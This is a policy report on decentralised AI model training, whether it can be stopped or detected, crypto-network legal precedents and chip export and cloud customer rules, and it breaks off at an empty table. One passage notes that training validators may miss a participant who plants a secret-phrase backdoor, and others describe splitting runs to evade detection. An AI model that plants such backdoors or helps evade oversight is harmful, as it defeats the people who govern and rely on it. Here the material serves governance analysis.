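Covenant-72B is the most impressive of these runs. The company Covenant AI trained it through Templar, its project on the Bittensor blockchain, which pays participants in tokens (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join or leave. Up to 20 participants could contribute to each round, and on average about 17 did. The model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, against 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a conventionally trained model from 2023 that used nearly twice as much text. Llama 2 did better on five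 of the other six tests.

Participants training Covenant-72B ran their chips for 20 minutes and then paused for 70 seconds to exchange updates, so the chips were busy about 94 per cent of the time. Lidin and colleagues give connection speeds of at most 500 megabits a second, but this does not fit their other figures. A compressed update is about 2 GB, and downloading 19 of them in 70 seconds requires over 4 gigabits a second. They may have meant megabytes, in which case participants needed connections much faster than home broadband.

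*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) still counted Covenant-72B as the largest published DiLoCo-type run. A single organisation with its own budget can easily use more compute than that run did. The research group Open Athena planned to train Marin in about three months with five times as much compute as Covenant-72B (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*).

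### Whether decentralised runs are catching up

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised training runs had used about a thousandth of the compute behind the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. It also found that decentralised runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest conventional ones. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts they will, and does not expect decentralised developers to gather that much computing power this decade.

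The record since 2024 supports those doubts. Covenant-72B came about 16 months after INTELLECT-1 and used eight times as much compute. That is growth of roughly fivefold a year, no faster than growth at the frontier. Much of the earlier growth came from starting with tiny experiments.

However, Ho and colleagues estimate that training becomes six times more efficient each year. At that rate, matching Kimi K3 two years from now would take only about 6 × 10^23 operations, slightly more than Covenant-72B used. But decentralised projects have so far achieved only part of these gains. Covenant-72B reached a similar level to Llama 2 nearly three years later, using more than half as much compute. A sixfold yearly gain would have cut the requirement to less than a hundredth of Llama 2's compute. The people who know the most efficient methods mostly work for companies that have their own data centres.

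A decentralised training run adds little danger while people can download stronger models. Kryś and colleagues point out that decentralised training would matter more if the companies that now publish their best weights stopped doing so.

### What a volunteer run would take

Training a leading model on ordinary people's graphics cards would take about 230,000 good consumer cards working for 100 days. This assumes a training run of 10^26 operations. Each card might perform 5 × 10^13 useful operations a second in training, so the run would take 2 × 10^12 card-seconds.

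That number is conceivable. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had about 280,000 graphics cards at its peak in 2020. Epoch AI calculates that a network with Folding@home's peak speed could perform 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. Bitcoin miners own equipment worth about $30 billion, and Epoch AI estimates that the same money spent on AI chips could support a training run of 3 × 10^27 operations. Mining machines can't train models, so the comparison shows only how much hardware people may buy when a network pays them.

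The electricity would be affordable too. A card drawing 350 watts for 100 days uses 840 kilowatt-hours, which costs about $126 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Many volunteers might accept that cost, and payments in tokens could cover it.

The estimate of 230,000 cards assumes that they work together as well as chips in a data centre do. If every eightfold increase in participants multiplies the compute needed by 1.5, as the early experiments suggest, 230,000 separate participants would need 11 times as much compute to reach the same quality. Adding cards to make up the difference increases the loss further, so the total needed would be around 4.6 million cards. Nobody has tested the rule anywhere near that scale, so these figures illustrate a possible loss of efficiency rather than forecast it.

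Memory is the more immediate obstacle, because DiLoCo requires each participant to hold the whole model. Training normally takes about 16 bytes per weight, since the machine stores the planned changes and several running averages as well as the weights. A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs about 1.1 terabytes, which explains why Covenant-72B's participants needed eight data-centre chips each. A consumer card with 32 GB could train a model of only about 2 billion weights by itself.

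Developers can also split the model, so that each machine holds a few layers and passes its results to the next. The start-up Pluralis Research compresses these results up to a hundredfold and has trained a model of 7.5 billion weights with volunteers. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) gives each block of layers its own training task, so that a machine can improve one block without waiting for the rest. Its small test model reached a prediction loss of 1.36, close to the figure of about 1.32 for a model trained normally, and each machine used only a few gigabytes of memory.

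Slow and unreliable machines remain a problem for this method. In Toth and Oprisa's simulations, the model learned as well as normal when 86 per cent of updates arrived in time, clearly worse when 22 per cent did, and not at all when none did.

### Failures and dishonest participants

A run with thousands of home computers would lose some of them every minute. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of DiLoCo designed for such conditions. A central program collects changes to the model from whichever groups of machines are ready, without waiting for the rest, and gives more weight to groups that have processed more text. A group that fails can rejoin later.

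A simulation covered 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, so one failed about every 26 seconds. Eight independent groups of chips still spent 88 per cent of their time on useful work, compared with 58 per cent for conventional training that drops failed machines and carries on. Models trained either way scored about the same on tests, but they had at most 9 billion weights, and all the real machines belonged to Google.

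Open participation also attracts people who want payment without doing the work, or who want to sabotage the model. In Covenant-72B, a program called a validator tested a sample of the updates. It measured how well the model predicted text before and after applying an update, and checked whether the update helped more on the participant's assigned text than on other text. If it did not, the validator gave the participant a negative score, because they had probably copied somebody else's work. The system also scaled each update so that none could dominate the average. About 24 participants submitted updates in a typical round, and the validator chose 17.

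These checks are good at catching participants who skip work or crudely sabotage the model. They are less reliable at catching a participant who trains in a hidden flaw, such as bad behaviour triggered by a secret phrase, because their updates could still improve the model's predictions on ordinary text.

Large companies are unlikely to use decentralised training, mainly because of its cost. Rahman estimates that a training run of 10^25 operations costs about three times as much over connections of 100 megabits a second as it does in one data centre. Decentralised training therefore appeals mostly to people who have no data centre, object to relying on one, or want to avoid attention.

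### One company with many sites

Large companies use the same methods to spread a run over several of their own data centres, because it is hard to find several gigawatts of electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a 10-gigawatt run could use a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model of 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second.

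Epoch AI uses *decentralised* for both a company's training run across several sites and a run on machines that a community contributes. Kryś and colleagues recommend calling the first *distributed* and keeping *decentralised* for community runs with no central coordinator.

By that strict definition, no decentralised run has happened yet. Kryś and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that no training system was fully decentralised, and Covenant-72B was not either:

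| | A company's own sites | Covenant-72B | A fully decentralised run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the machines | The company | At least 70 participants | Many participants |
| Who accepts changes to the model | The company | A validator | The participants' machines, under shared rules |
| Who has the weights during training | The company | Every active participant | The participants, whole or in parts |
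| How an authority could stop it | Order the company to stop | Act against Covenant AI, the validator or the storage supplier | Stop most of the participants |

### Whether anyone can switch a run off

Kryś and colleagues warn that a fully decentralised training run would have no obvious point at which to intervene, because there would be no single site to inspect and no operator to fine, and the network would replace any machine that the police seized. This "no off-switch" problem, as they call it, would be worse if the same network also ran the finished model. Serving an ordinary open-weight model to many users still requires expensive machines, mostly in data centres that a government can find.

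An order against Cloudflare, the validator or Covenant AI would probably have halted the Covenant-72B training run, at least until somebody rebuilt the missing part. Participants exchanged their updates through storage accounts at Cloudflare, an American company subject to American courts. The validator decided whose work counted, and Covenant AI wrote the software and chose the training text.

Even the underlying blockchain may have been centrally controlled. Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, and its founder, Sam Dare, called the network "decentralization theatre". Dare alleged that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controlled the three-person group that manages upgrades, and had cut off token payments to Covenant AI's projects, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Steeves replied that he could not suspend such payments, according to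 The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). Either way, three identifiable people managed the network's upgrades, though that does not settle whether the law can hold such people responsible.

Developers are working to remove these weak points. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, for example, replaces the exact exchange between all participants with a looser one in which machines mix their weights gradually. It was tested on models with up to about a billion weights. A larger system of this kind could combine updates without a central program, but it would still need a way to reject bad ones.

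Stopping a decentralised run also achieves less than stopping a company's run. Every participant in Covenant-72B had the current weights, so halting the run halfway would have left dozens of people with a half-trained model that they could keep training. Rules that require approval before release depend on a period in which only the developer has the weights. An open run like this one has no such period, so an authority would have to act before training starts.

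Kryś and colleagues also see benefits. A collectively owned model could reduce dependence on a few large companies, and hospitals or carmakers could help train a model on private data without handing the data over. Decentralised training does not reduce the number of operations a model needs, so chip export controls would still have some effect.

### Detecting a run

Projects like Covenant-72B are easy to find because they recruit participants in public. Detection is a problem mainly when one developer secretly splits a training run to avoid legal duties. That developer is an operator whom a court could punish, so few runs both lack an operator and are hard to detect.

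Size and electricity use can reveal a large data centre, but Rahman concludes that they would not reveal a training run spread over enough small sites, and that monitoring internet traffic probably would not either. A cloud company can often recognise training on its own machines. Ansari cites software that did so with 95 per cent accuracy when customers were not trying to hide it, but accuracy falls when a run is spread over several companies. Each company sees only part of the run, and Kryś and colleagues expect detection to be difficult unless the companies share information.

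Rahman estimates that a determined developer could secretly reach 10^25 operations with about $31 million of hardware, and 10^26 with about $3.8 billion. Spreading the work loses efficiency, so the larger run would produce a model only about as good as one from an efficient conventional run of 2 × 10^25 operations, which is less than Kimi K3 probably used. Buying billions of dollars' worth of chips leaves records and involves many people, and Rahman expects chip registers, whistleblowers and ordinary investigations to work better than technical surveillance.

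The estimates are uncertain in both directions. Rahman extrapolated them to thousands of participants from experiments with at most 16 participants and 16 billion weights. They also assume the developer has two years and unlimited good training text. On the other hand, Covenant-72B compressed its updates about nine times as much as Rahman had first assumed was practical, with almost no loss of quality.

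## Legal responsibility in crypto-asset networks

Regulators and courts had to deal with networks without an operator several years before anyone trained a sizeable AI model on one. Most of the cases concern *blockchains*, which are records of payments in crypto-assets such as bitcoin and ether. Thousands of computers with different owners each keep a copy. A *smart contract* is a program stored on a blockchain that runs automatically when someone sends it a transaction. Its authors can keep a key that lets them change the program, or give up the key permanently. A *DAO* (decentralised autonomous organisation) is a group that manages such software by voting, usually with one vote per token held.

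American authorities have tried to hold a network's members and developers responsible for what happened on it, and to restrict its code on the same grounds. China mainly targeted the computers that ran such networks.

### The control test

A *control test* places legal duties on whoever can change a system, stop it or direct its assets. A company with this control has those duties even if it calls its service decentralised. Programmers who only publish code do not. The versions in use differ on how much power counts as control.

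FinCEN, the US Treasury's bureau for financial crime, regulates *money transmitters*, which accept money or crypto-assets from one person and pass them to another. They have to register, keep records and report suspicious payments. In May 2019 FinCEN said that companies holding customers' coins are money transmitters, but that people who publish software with which users hold their own coins are not, even if the software hides who paid whom. The advocacy group Coin Center quotes FinCEN: "An anonymizing software provider is not a money transmitter."

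Some wallets need two keys to release a payment, one from the user and one from a company. According to JD Supra's *FinCEN Issues Convertible Virtual Currency Guidance and Advisory*, FinCEN does not treat a company that only adds the second key as a money transmitter, because it lacks "total independent control" over the money. Smart contracts are harder to classify. The law firm Jones Day (2019) explains that if a decentralised application accepts and transfers value, FinCEN may apply the money transmitter rules to the application, its owners and operators, or both, as it does with bitcoin cash machines. Unlike a cash machine, however, a contract that nobody can change may have no owner.

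The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, uses a broader test. Its 2021 guidance places no duties on software itself, but people who keep "control or sufficient influence" over a service may have duties, even if the service looks decentralised. Signs of influence include profiting from the service and being able to change its settings. The guidance has legal force only where countries write it into their own law.

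The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has applied to crypto-asset services since December 2024. Under recital 22, it covers services that are partly decentralised, but not those provided "in a fully decentralised manner without any intermediary". MiCA does not define "fully", so a single company running a service's main website might be enough to bring that service under the regulation.

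Members of the U.S. Congress have proposed a narrower test in the *Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act of 2026*, which would exempt "non-controlling" developers and providers from money transmission rules. Coin Center explains that a person has control under the bill if they have the legal right or unilateral ability to "control, initiate, or effectuate transactions" with users' assets. Axios' *Blockchain clarity* (2025) notes that an earlier version would also have protected the people who keep decentralised networks running.

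The four tests can give different answers about the same person:

| Person | FinCEN, 2019 | FATF | MiCA | US bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company that holds customers' coins | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not protected |
| Programmer who publishes a wallet program and does nothing else | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Protected |
| One of five people with keys to change a contract, where three must agree | Probably not covered | Probably covered | Possibly covered | Probably protected |
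| Owner of a website that charges a fee for access to an unchangeable contract | Unclear | Probably covered | Probably covered | Probably protected |

The US bill is unlikely to become law this year. It is section 604 of the Senate Banking Committee's text of the Clarity Act, a larger bill on crypto-asset markets. The committee kept the developer protections and, according to Coin Center, never voted on an amendment by Senator Catherine Cortez Masto that would have severely weakened them. But on 15 September 2026 a vote to move the Clarity Act forward in the full Senate failed by 49 to 50, short of the 60 votes it needed (CBS News, *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*, 2026). The bill expires on 3 January 2027 (Daodu, *Does the CLARITY Act Die on January 3?*, 2026). According to an industry study, the Senate could still advance it before then but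 probably will not (described in Bulusu, *Democratic Senate can't thwart crypto rules but may slow regulatory process*, 2026).

Coin Center explains that section 301 of the Clarity Act contains a second test, which concerns how decentralised a whole trading service is. Services that are not decentralised enough would face securities rules and anti-money-laundering duties. A developer could therefore pass the test in section 604 while the service failed the one in section 301.

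Supporters of section 604 want to separate writing software from providing financial services. Senator Ron Wyden, one of the sponsors, argues in *Lummis, Wyden Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Blockchain Developers*, published by Senator Lummis's office, that the government can regulate digital assets but should not tell developers what code they may write. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also supports the section, though it dislikes other parts of the Clarity Act. Police organisations oppose it. According to *CLARITY Act Reignites Debate over Crypto Developer Liability*, they do not object to people who "merely write or publish software code", but fear that the section would also exempt some intermediaries.

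The police have a good argument against the word "unilateral", because five people who share control of a contract can together redirect all the money in it, even though none of them can do so alone. Congress could close this gap by treating people who act together as a single person, which would not affect a programmer who only publishes code.

### Members of a DAO

In 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, sued Ooki DAO, a decentralised autonomous organisation. The company bZeroX had run software for leveraged bets on crypto prices, a business that requires registration. In August 2021 it handed control of the software to its token holders, who later took the name Ooki DAO. The CFTC alleged that bZeroX's founders hoped this would put the software beyond regulators' reach.

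In September 2022 the company and its two founders settled for $250,000, and the CFTC sued the DAO for continuing the same business. The CFTC delivered the court papers through the help chat on Ooki's website and a post in the members' forum. Judge William Orrick, in San Francisco, accepted this method of delivery. He also held that the CFTC could sue the DAO as an *unincorporated association*, a group of people who act together without forming a company. The DAO never appeared in court. In June 2023 Orrick ordered it to pay $643,542, banned it from trading and ordered the closure of its website.

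The CFTC had defined the DAO's members as the token holders who voted. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented, arguing that no statute made people liable merely for voting. The court did not have to decide whether voters were liable, because its judgment was against the DAO as a group rather than any individual voter.

Private lawsuits have come closer to holding individual members liable. In *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, an investor who had lost money on Lido's tokens sued the DAO and four investment firms that held large numbers of them. Lido pools customers' ether and earns fees by helping to run the Ethereum blockchain. In November 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria let the case proceed on the theory that Lido was a *general partnership*, which American law can recognise whenever people run a business together for profit, even if they did not mean to form one. He kept three of the firms in the case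 because the investor alleged that they had actively helped to run Lido. He dismissed the claims against the fourth, Robot Ventures, because the complaint did not describe a comparable role.

In this preliminary ruling, the court decided only that the allegations, if true, could support a claim. The consequences could still be serious, because each general partner can be liable for all of the partnership's debts. Suppose a court awards $10 million against a DAO that has $1 million left. A firm with 2 per cent of the tokens might have to pay the remaining $9 million and then try to recover part of it from the other partners, many of them anonymous. Claimants will pursue members who are rich and easy to find.

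The distinction between the four firms also gives token holders a reason not to vote, which would leave control with fewer people. Wyoming has offered a remedy since 2024 by letting a non-profit DAO with at least 100 members register as a legal entity. Its members are then not personally liable for its debts, and claimants can sue the entity instead.

### Sanctions on code

Tornado Cash is a *mixer*, a service that hides where crypto-assets came from. It consists of smart contracts on Ethereum, each of which accepts deposits of one fixed size, such as 1 ether. A depositor receives a secret code that lets them later withdraw the same amount to a new address without revealing which deposit was theirs. If 1,000 people have money in a contract, an outsider has a one in 1,000 chance of guessing which of them made a given withdrawal. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change the main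 contracts.

On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, saying that people had used it to launder more than $7 billion since 2019. North Korean hackers were among its users. The list included the addresses of its contracts, so Americans could no longer lawfully use them, and six users sued.

The plaintiffs lost at first, but in November 2024 the Fifth Circuit ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The sanctions law lets the president block property in which a foreigner has an interest. The court reasoned that owning something includes being able to keep others from using it, and nobody could keep anyone from using the unchangeable contracts. Even the North Koreans could still use them after the sanctions. The court therefore held that these contracts were not property. It acknowledged the danger of leaving them unregulated, but said Congress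 would have to change the law.

According to *Is Tornado Cash Legal in the US Now?* (Stone, 2026), the Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025. A Texas court then barred the Treasury from reimposing the sanctions.

The ruling covers only contracts that nobody can change. If a developer keeps a key that can change the contract, the argument that nobody owns it is much weaker, and sanctions may still be possible. Developers who expect sanctions therefore have a reason to give up their keys, even though they could then no longer fix flaws or block thieves. Congress could remove that incentive by letting the Treasury forbid transactions with a program whether or not anyone owns it, though such a law would raise free-speech questions.

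### Developers

Some mixer developers plainly control their customers' money. Roman Sterlingov ran Bitcoin Fog, which took in customers' bitcoin and paid out other bitcoin in its place. A court sentenced him to twelve and a half years in prison, and an appeals court later upheld his conviction, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

In 2023 prosecutors in New York charged Roman Storm, a co-founder of Tornado Cash, with conspiring to launder money, violate sanctions and run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, although he never held users' money. They argued that Tornado Cash included not just its smart contracts but also a website, which Storm and his partners maintained, and a network of paid intermediaries that helped users withdraw money privately.

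Storm replied that nobody can transmit money without controlling it. Judge Katherine Polk Failla rejected this argument in September 2024, holding that the criminal statute covers transferring funds by any means and does not require control. FinCEN's distinction between software and services therefore protected him less than it had seemed to.

In August 2025 a jury convicted Storm on the licensing charge, which carries up to five years in prison, but could not agree on the other two charges. Stone reports that a retrial on those charges will begin on 26 April 2027. In May 2024 a Dutch court had convicted Storm's colleague Alexey Pertsev of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison, and he appealed.

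The founders of Samourai Wallet, a bitcoin wallet with a built-in mixer, went to prison. Users kept their own keys, but Samourai's server arranged the joint transactions that mixed their coins. Before charging the founders, prosecutors had asked FinCEN's staff for an informal view. The staff replied that Samourai was probably not a money transmitter under the 2019 guidance, because it did not hold users' money. The founders' lawyers learned of this only about a year after the charges. Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill nevertheless pleaded guilty to the licensing charge in July 2025, and that November a judge sentenced Rodriguez to five years and Hill to four. Stone found no pardons for the makers of either mixer by 5 December 2026.

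The two American cases are weaker precedents for punishing the publication of code than they look. In both, prosecutors relied on evidence that the developers ran part of the service day to day, such as a website or a server, and knew criminals were using it. Rodriguez and Hill had also encouraged criminals to use their service. A programmer who published a mixer's code and had no further involvement would have a much better defence, especially against a laundering charge, which requires knowledge.

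The Justice Department has since moved towards its own control test. In August 2025 a senior official, Matthew Galeotti, said the department would not bring new licensing charges over truly decentralised software if no third party had custody and control of users' assets. A later administration can drop this policy. Section 604 would probably make the protection more durable, but it would not excuse a developer who knowingly helped launder money.

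### Tornado Cash after the sanctions

The August 2022 sanctions on Tornado Cash allow a rough test of what a government can achieve against software it cannot remove. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared activity before and after the sanctions. It used the public record of every deposit and withdrawal in Tornado Cash's four ether pools from January 2020 to December 2023.

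Use fell sharply and stayed low:

| Weekly average | Before the sanctions | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |
| New addresses making deposits | 297 | 70 | −76% |

Combined deposits and withdrawals on Tornado Cash fell by 72 per cent. The contracts still worked as before, so the fall came from people's decisions and the loss of convenient access. The main websites went offline, and some exchanges blocked transactions involving Tornado Cash addresses.

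Brownworth and colleagues still consider the mixer viable because three of its four pools held more money on average after the sanctions than before. This reading is generous, since the pool for deposits of 100 ether, which held most of the money, shrank by about 4,300 ether on average, while the other three together gained about 2,400. The earlier average is also lowered by data from as far back as January 2020, when the service was new and its pools were nearly empty. The recovery is more convincing in the two smallest pools, which returned to the level they had reached just before the sanctions.

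The study also covers the people who run Ethereum, including *builders*, who assemble transactions into blocks, and *proposers*, who choose which block joins the blockchain next. The share of blocks with Tornado Cash transactions generally rose after September 2022. But on 17 August 2023 a trial court upheld the sanctions, in the ruling that the Fifth Circuit later reversed. By the end of that month, builders responsible for 89 per cent of blocks had stopped including Tornado Cash transactions. Most of the remaining Tornado Cash transactions then went through one firm, Titan Builder, which made 10.6 per cent of all blocks.

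Profit does not seem to explain why some continued. Blocks with Tornado Cash transactions paid 15 to 23 per cent less in priority fees, the extra fees users offer for faster processing. Brownworth and colleagues think the refusal to cooperate was philosophical. They also think Ethereum's resistance to censorship is fragile because it relies on so few builders.

Ethereum would probably still process a user's transaction even if most block builders refused it. The network adds a block every 12 seconds. If the builder Titan alone accepted the transaction, the user would wait about nine or ten blocks, or just under two minutes. If Titan also refused and the builders still willing produced only 1 per cent of blocks, the wait would be about 20 minutes, which a money launderer can easily tolerate. Anyone can become a builder, so a government would have to persuade nearly all of them, including those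 abroad, to refuse the transaction.

The study cannot isolate the effect of the sanctions on use. It compares Tornado Cash before and after the sanctions, without a similar unsanctioned service as a control, and Dutch police arrested Pertsev two days after the announcement. The 72 per cent fall is best read as the combined effect of that month's events and a wider slump in crypto markets. The data also cannot show how many Americans obeyed, because addresses do not reveal nationality and most foreigners had no duty to stop using the service.

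The study also did not follow former users to other mixers, so it cannot show whether less money was laundered overall. In March 2024 the analysis firm Elliptic reported that North Korean hackers were using Tornado Cash again after authorities shut down another mixer they used.

### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

In 2021 China acted against the physical machines behind the Bitcoin network. Bitcoin *miners* use specialised computers to compete at solving puzzles, and the winner adds the next block and collects a reward. The government announced a crackdown on mining in May, provinces ordered mining sites to close over the following weeks, and national agencies banned the industry in September.

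The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, at Cambridge University, estimates where mining takes place. Most miners join *pools*, which combine their computing power and share the rewards. Several pools, which together had roughly a third of the network's computing power, gave the centre the locations of their members' internet addresses. The centre used each country's share of this sample to estimate its share of the whole network's computing power.

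China's estimated share of mining fell from 44 per cent in May 2021 to zero in July. The network's total computing power roughly halved between mid-May and early July. By August the United States had 35 per cent of mining, about twice its share in April, and Kazakhstan had 18 per cent. The network's computing power was back to its earlier level by about the end of the year.

Bitcoin kept running throughout. Its software adjusts the difficulty of the puzzles about every two weeks to keep the time between blocks near ten minutes. On 3 July the software made the puzzles 28 per cent easier, the largest reduction in Bitcoin's history, and the remaining miners could then add blocks at close to the normal pace.

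China's recorded share of mining rose from zero in August 2021 to 22 per cent in September. Nobody can rebuild an industry of that size in a month, so many miners had probably kept working in secret and sent their traffic through foreign addresses, as Cambridge's researchers also concluded. The zero recorded for July and August was therefore almost certainly too low. The figures still imply that Chinese mining fell by more than half between May and September, since both China's share and the network as a whole shrank.

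The data are good evidence that a determined government can close or drive out most large mining sites on its territory, because nothing else that happened in those weeks plausibly explains why half the network disappeared and then returned in other countries. The data are much weaker evidence of how many miners stayed, since the estimates depend on internet addresses that miners can disguise and on mining pools that may not be typical.

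The ban also had unusual advantages. Mining sites are noisy and use enormous amounts of electricity, often from state-controlled grid companies, and China's government faces few legal challenges. A court in the United States would probably have delayed a similar order. Because displaced miners could move to other countries, the ban does not show what would happen if every major country banned mining at once.

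### What authorities could reach

Governments succeeded mainly where a part of the network had a known owner or a fixed location:

| Part of the network | What happened | Could authorities reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Websites | A court ordered Ooki's to close, Tornado Cash's went offline, and police seized Samourai's | Yes, though others can put up copies |
| Exchanges and issuers of tokens | Some exchanges blocked Tornado Cash addresses, and Circle froze its dollar-backed tokens held there | Yes |
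| Founders | Courts convicted Storm, Pertsev, Rodriguez and Hill | Yes, if they live in or travel to a cooperating country |
| DAO members | Large investment firms had to defend a lawsuit | Only those whom claimants can identify |
| Servers and mining machines | Police seized Samourai's server in Iceland, and China closed mining sites | Yes, within a country or with foreign help |
| Copies of the code | GitHub removed Tornado Cash's code, and others reposted it | Hardly |
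| Unchangeable contracts | Tornado Cash's kept running under sanctions | No |

Samourai's mixing service depended on a single server, and it stopped for everyone when police seized that server in April 2024. Tornado Cash's contracts, by contrast, kept working after two of its founders were arrested, because every computer on Ethereum held a copy. But Samourai's code was public, and in 2025, about a year after the seizure, anonymous developers used it to start a new version called Ashigaru.

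Pressure on websites and exchanges worked unusually well against Tornado Cash because a mixer hides each user's transactions among those of other users. Each lawful user who left made it slightly easier to trace the criminals who stayed. Most software does not have this weakness. A downloaded AI model, for example, works just as well when few other people use it.

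## Rules for suppliers of computing power

Training a large model, like mining Bitcoin but unlike running a cryptocurrency mixer, requires thousands of expensive machines that somebody has to make, sell, house and power. Governments can therefore regulate companies that export or rent out AI chips, whoever designs the model. The United States has restricted chip exports to China since 2022, and in November 2026 it extended the controls to some foreign data centres with Chinese customers. Rules for checking who rents chips are much less developed.

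### Chip exports and smuggling

American export rules rate a chip by its *total processing performance* (TPP), which is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,840. Data-centre chips rated at 4,800 or more generally need a licence for China. The American government allows China to buy some of them, including Nvidia's H200, but not the newer Blackwell chips.

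Smuggling is the main weakness of these controls. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, diverted at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, nearly 50 times the value of the $160 million network that American prosecutors broke up. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have also needed a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. Konstantin Pilz of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, told Rogelberg that smugglers will probably move to Japan, Taiwan and Europe.

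Congress may soon tighten the controls. The House's defence bill for 2027 now includes the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). As first introduced, the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block chip sales to China, much as it can with arms sales. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to include a way to confirm their location, and the Match Act concerns the machines that make chips. The negotiated text may differ in detail.

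The bill was due before the House Rules Committee on 9 December, with final votes in both chambers to follow, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Days earlier, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had endorsed the chip measures (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)).

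### Renting chips instead of buying them

BIS, the Commerce Department's export bureau, decided in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export and confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore legally use chips in Malaysia that it was barred from buying. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them.

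The November rule narrows this gap by controlling the hardware. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a company needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 758 H100s) to companies headquartered, or with a parent headquartered, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers a data centre that already has the chips and later takes on such customers. Data centres that were already serving them have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

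The same rule removed entry 4E091, the unenforced control on the weights of closed models, from the export regulations. This settles whether the entry had survived.

The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, since no chip leaves the country. Rogelberg cites the Center for Technology and Statecraft's estimate that American data centres provide about 13 per cent of China's remote access to American AI chips. Most of that access goes to ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese founder, which the centre expects to be renting the equivalent of 60,000 top Blackwell chips in the United States by the end of 2026. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 10,000 to 200,000, and some of the chips may serve TikTok rather than train models. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, suggests that Chinese companies prefer to rent in other countries because Washington can gather intelligence more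 easily at home. This is a reason to monitor American rentals before banning them.

Congress has considered broader powers. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let the Commerce Department control remote use of chips as it controls their export. The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June, would only create a voluntary system for cloud companies to report suspected misuse, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). Such a system mostly helps companies that already want to cooperate.

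### Checking who the customer is

A *know-your-customer rule* requires a supplier to identify its customers, keep records on them and report some customers. Banks have had such duties for decades. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed similar duties for American cloud companies. They would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

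The department does not appear to have issued a final rule. The proposal drew on two executive orders. President Trump rescinded the one that called for reports on AI training, but the order on identity checks, which he signed in January 2021, is separate. A later rule could therefore require the checks without the reports.

The proposal covered only foreign customers, but a company has to identify all its customers to find out which are foreign. The proposal also defined a cloud provider broadly enough to include an American who rents out a single gaming computer.

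A threshold would make the duty more reasonable. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which providers count each customer's AI chip-hours and act when the total reaches a set share of a legal limit. Providers would not need to see the customer's data or code. Suppose the limit is 10^24 operations. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so a customer would reach the limit after about 694,000 chip-hours.

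If the same customer split the work evenly among 100 suppliers, each would see about 6,940 chip-hours, which looks like an ordinary job and is equivalent to running one eight-chip server for five weeks. To detect the split, suppliers would have to share customer records, which creates a privacy problem. Kryś and colleagues warned in 2025 that work on identity checks and monitoring was too slow to deal with such splitting.

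### Who could act on Akash

Akash Network, the marketplace where owners of machines bid for customers' jobs, has several parts that a rule could target. The American company Overclock Labs created it and runs a website, Akash Console, where customers can arrange jobs and pay by card. Customers can also send requests directly to the network. *Validators* run the blockchain that records bids and payments. A customer's deposit is held in an account on that blockchain, and the software gradually releases it to the machine's owner while the job runs.

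| Part of Akash | Could it check customers? | Could it refuse a job? | Could it stop payment? |
|---|---|---|---|
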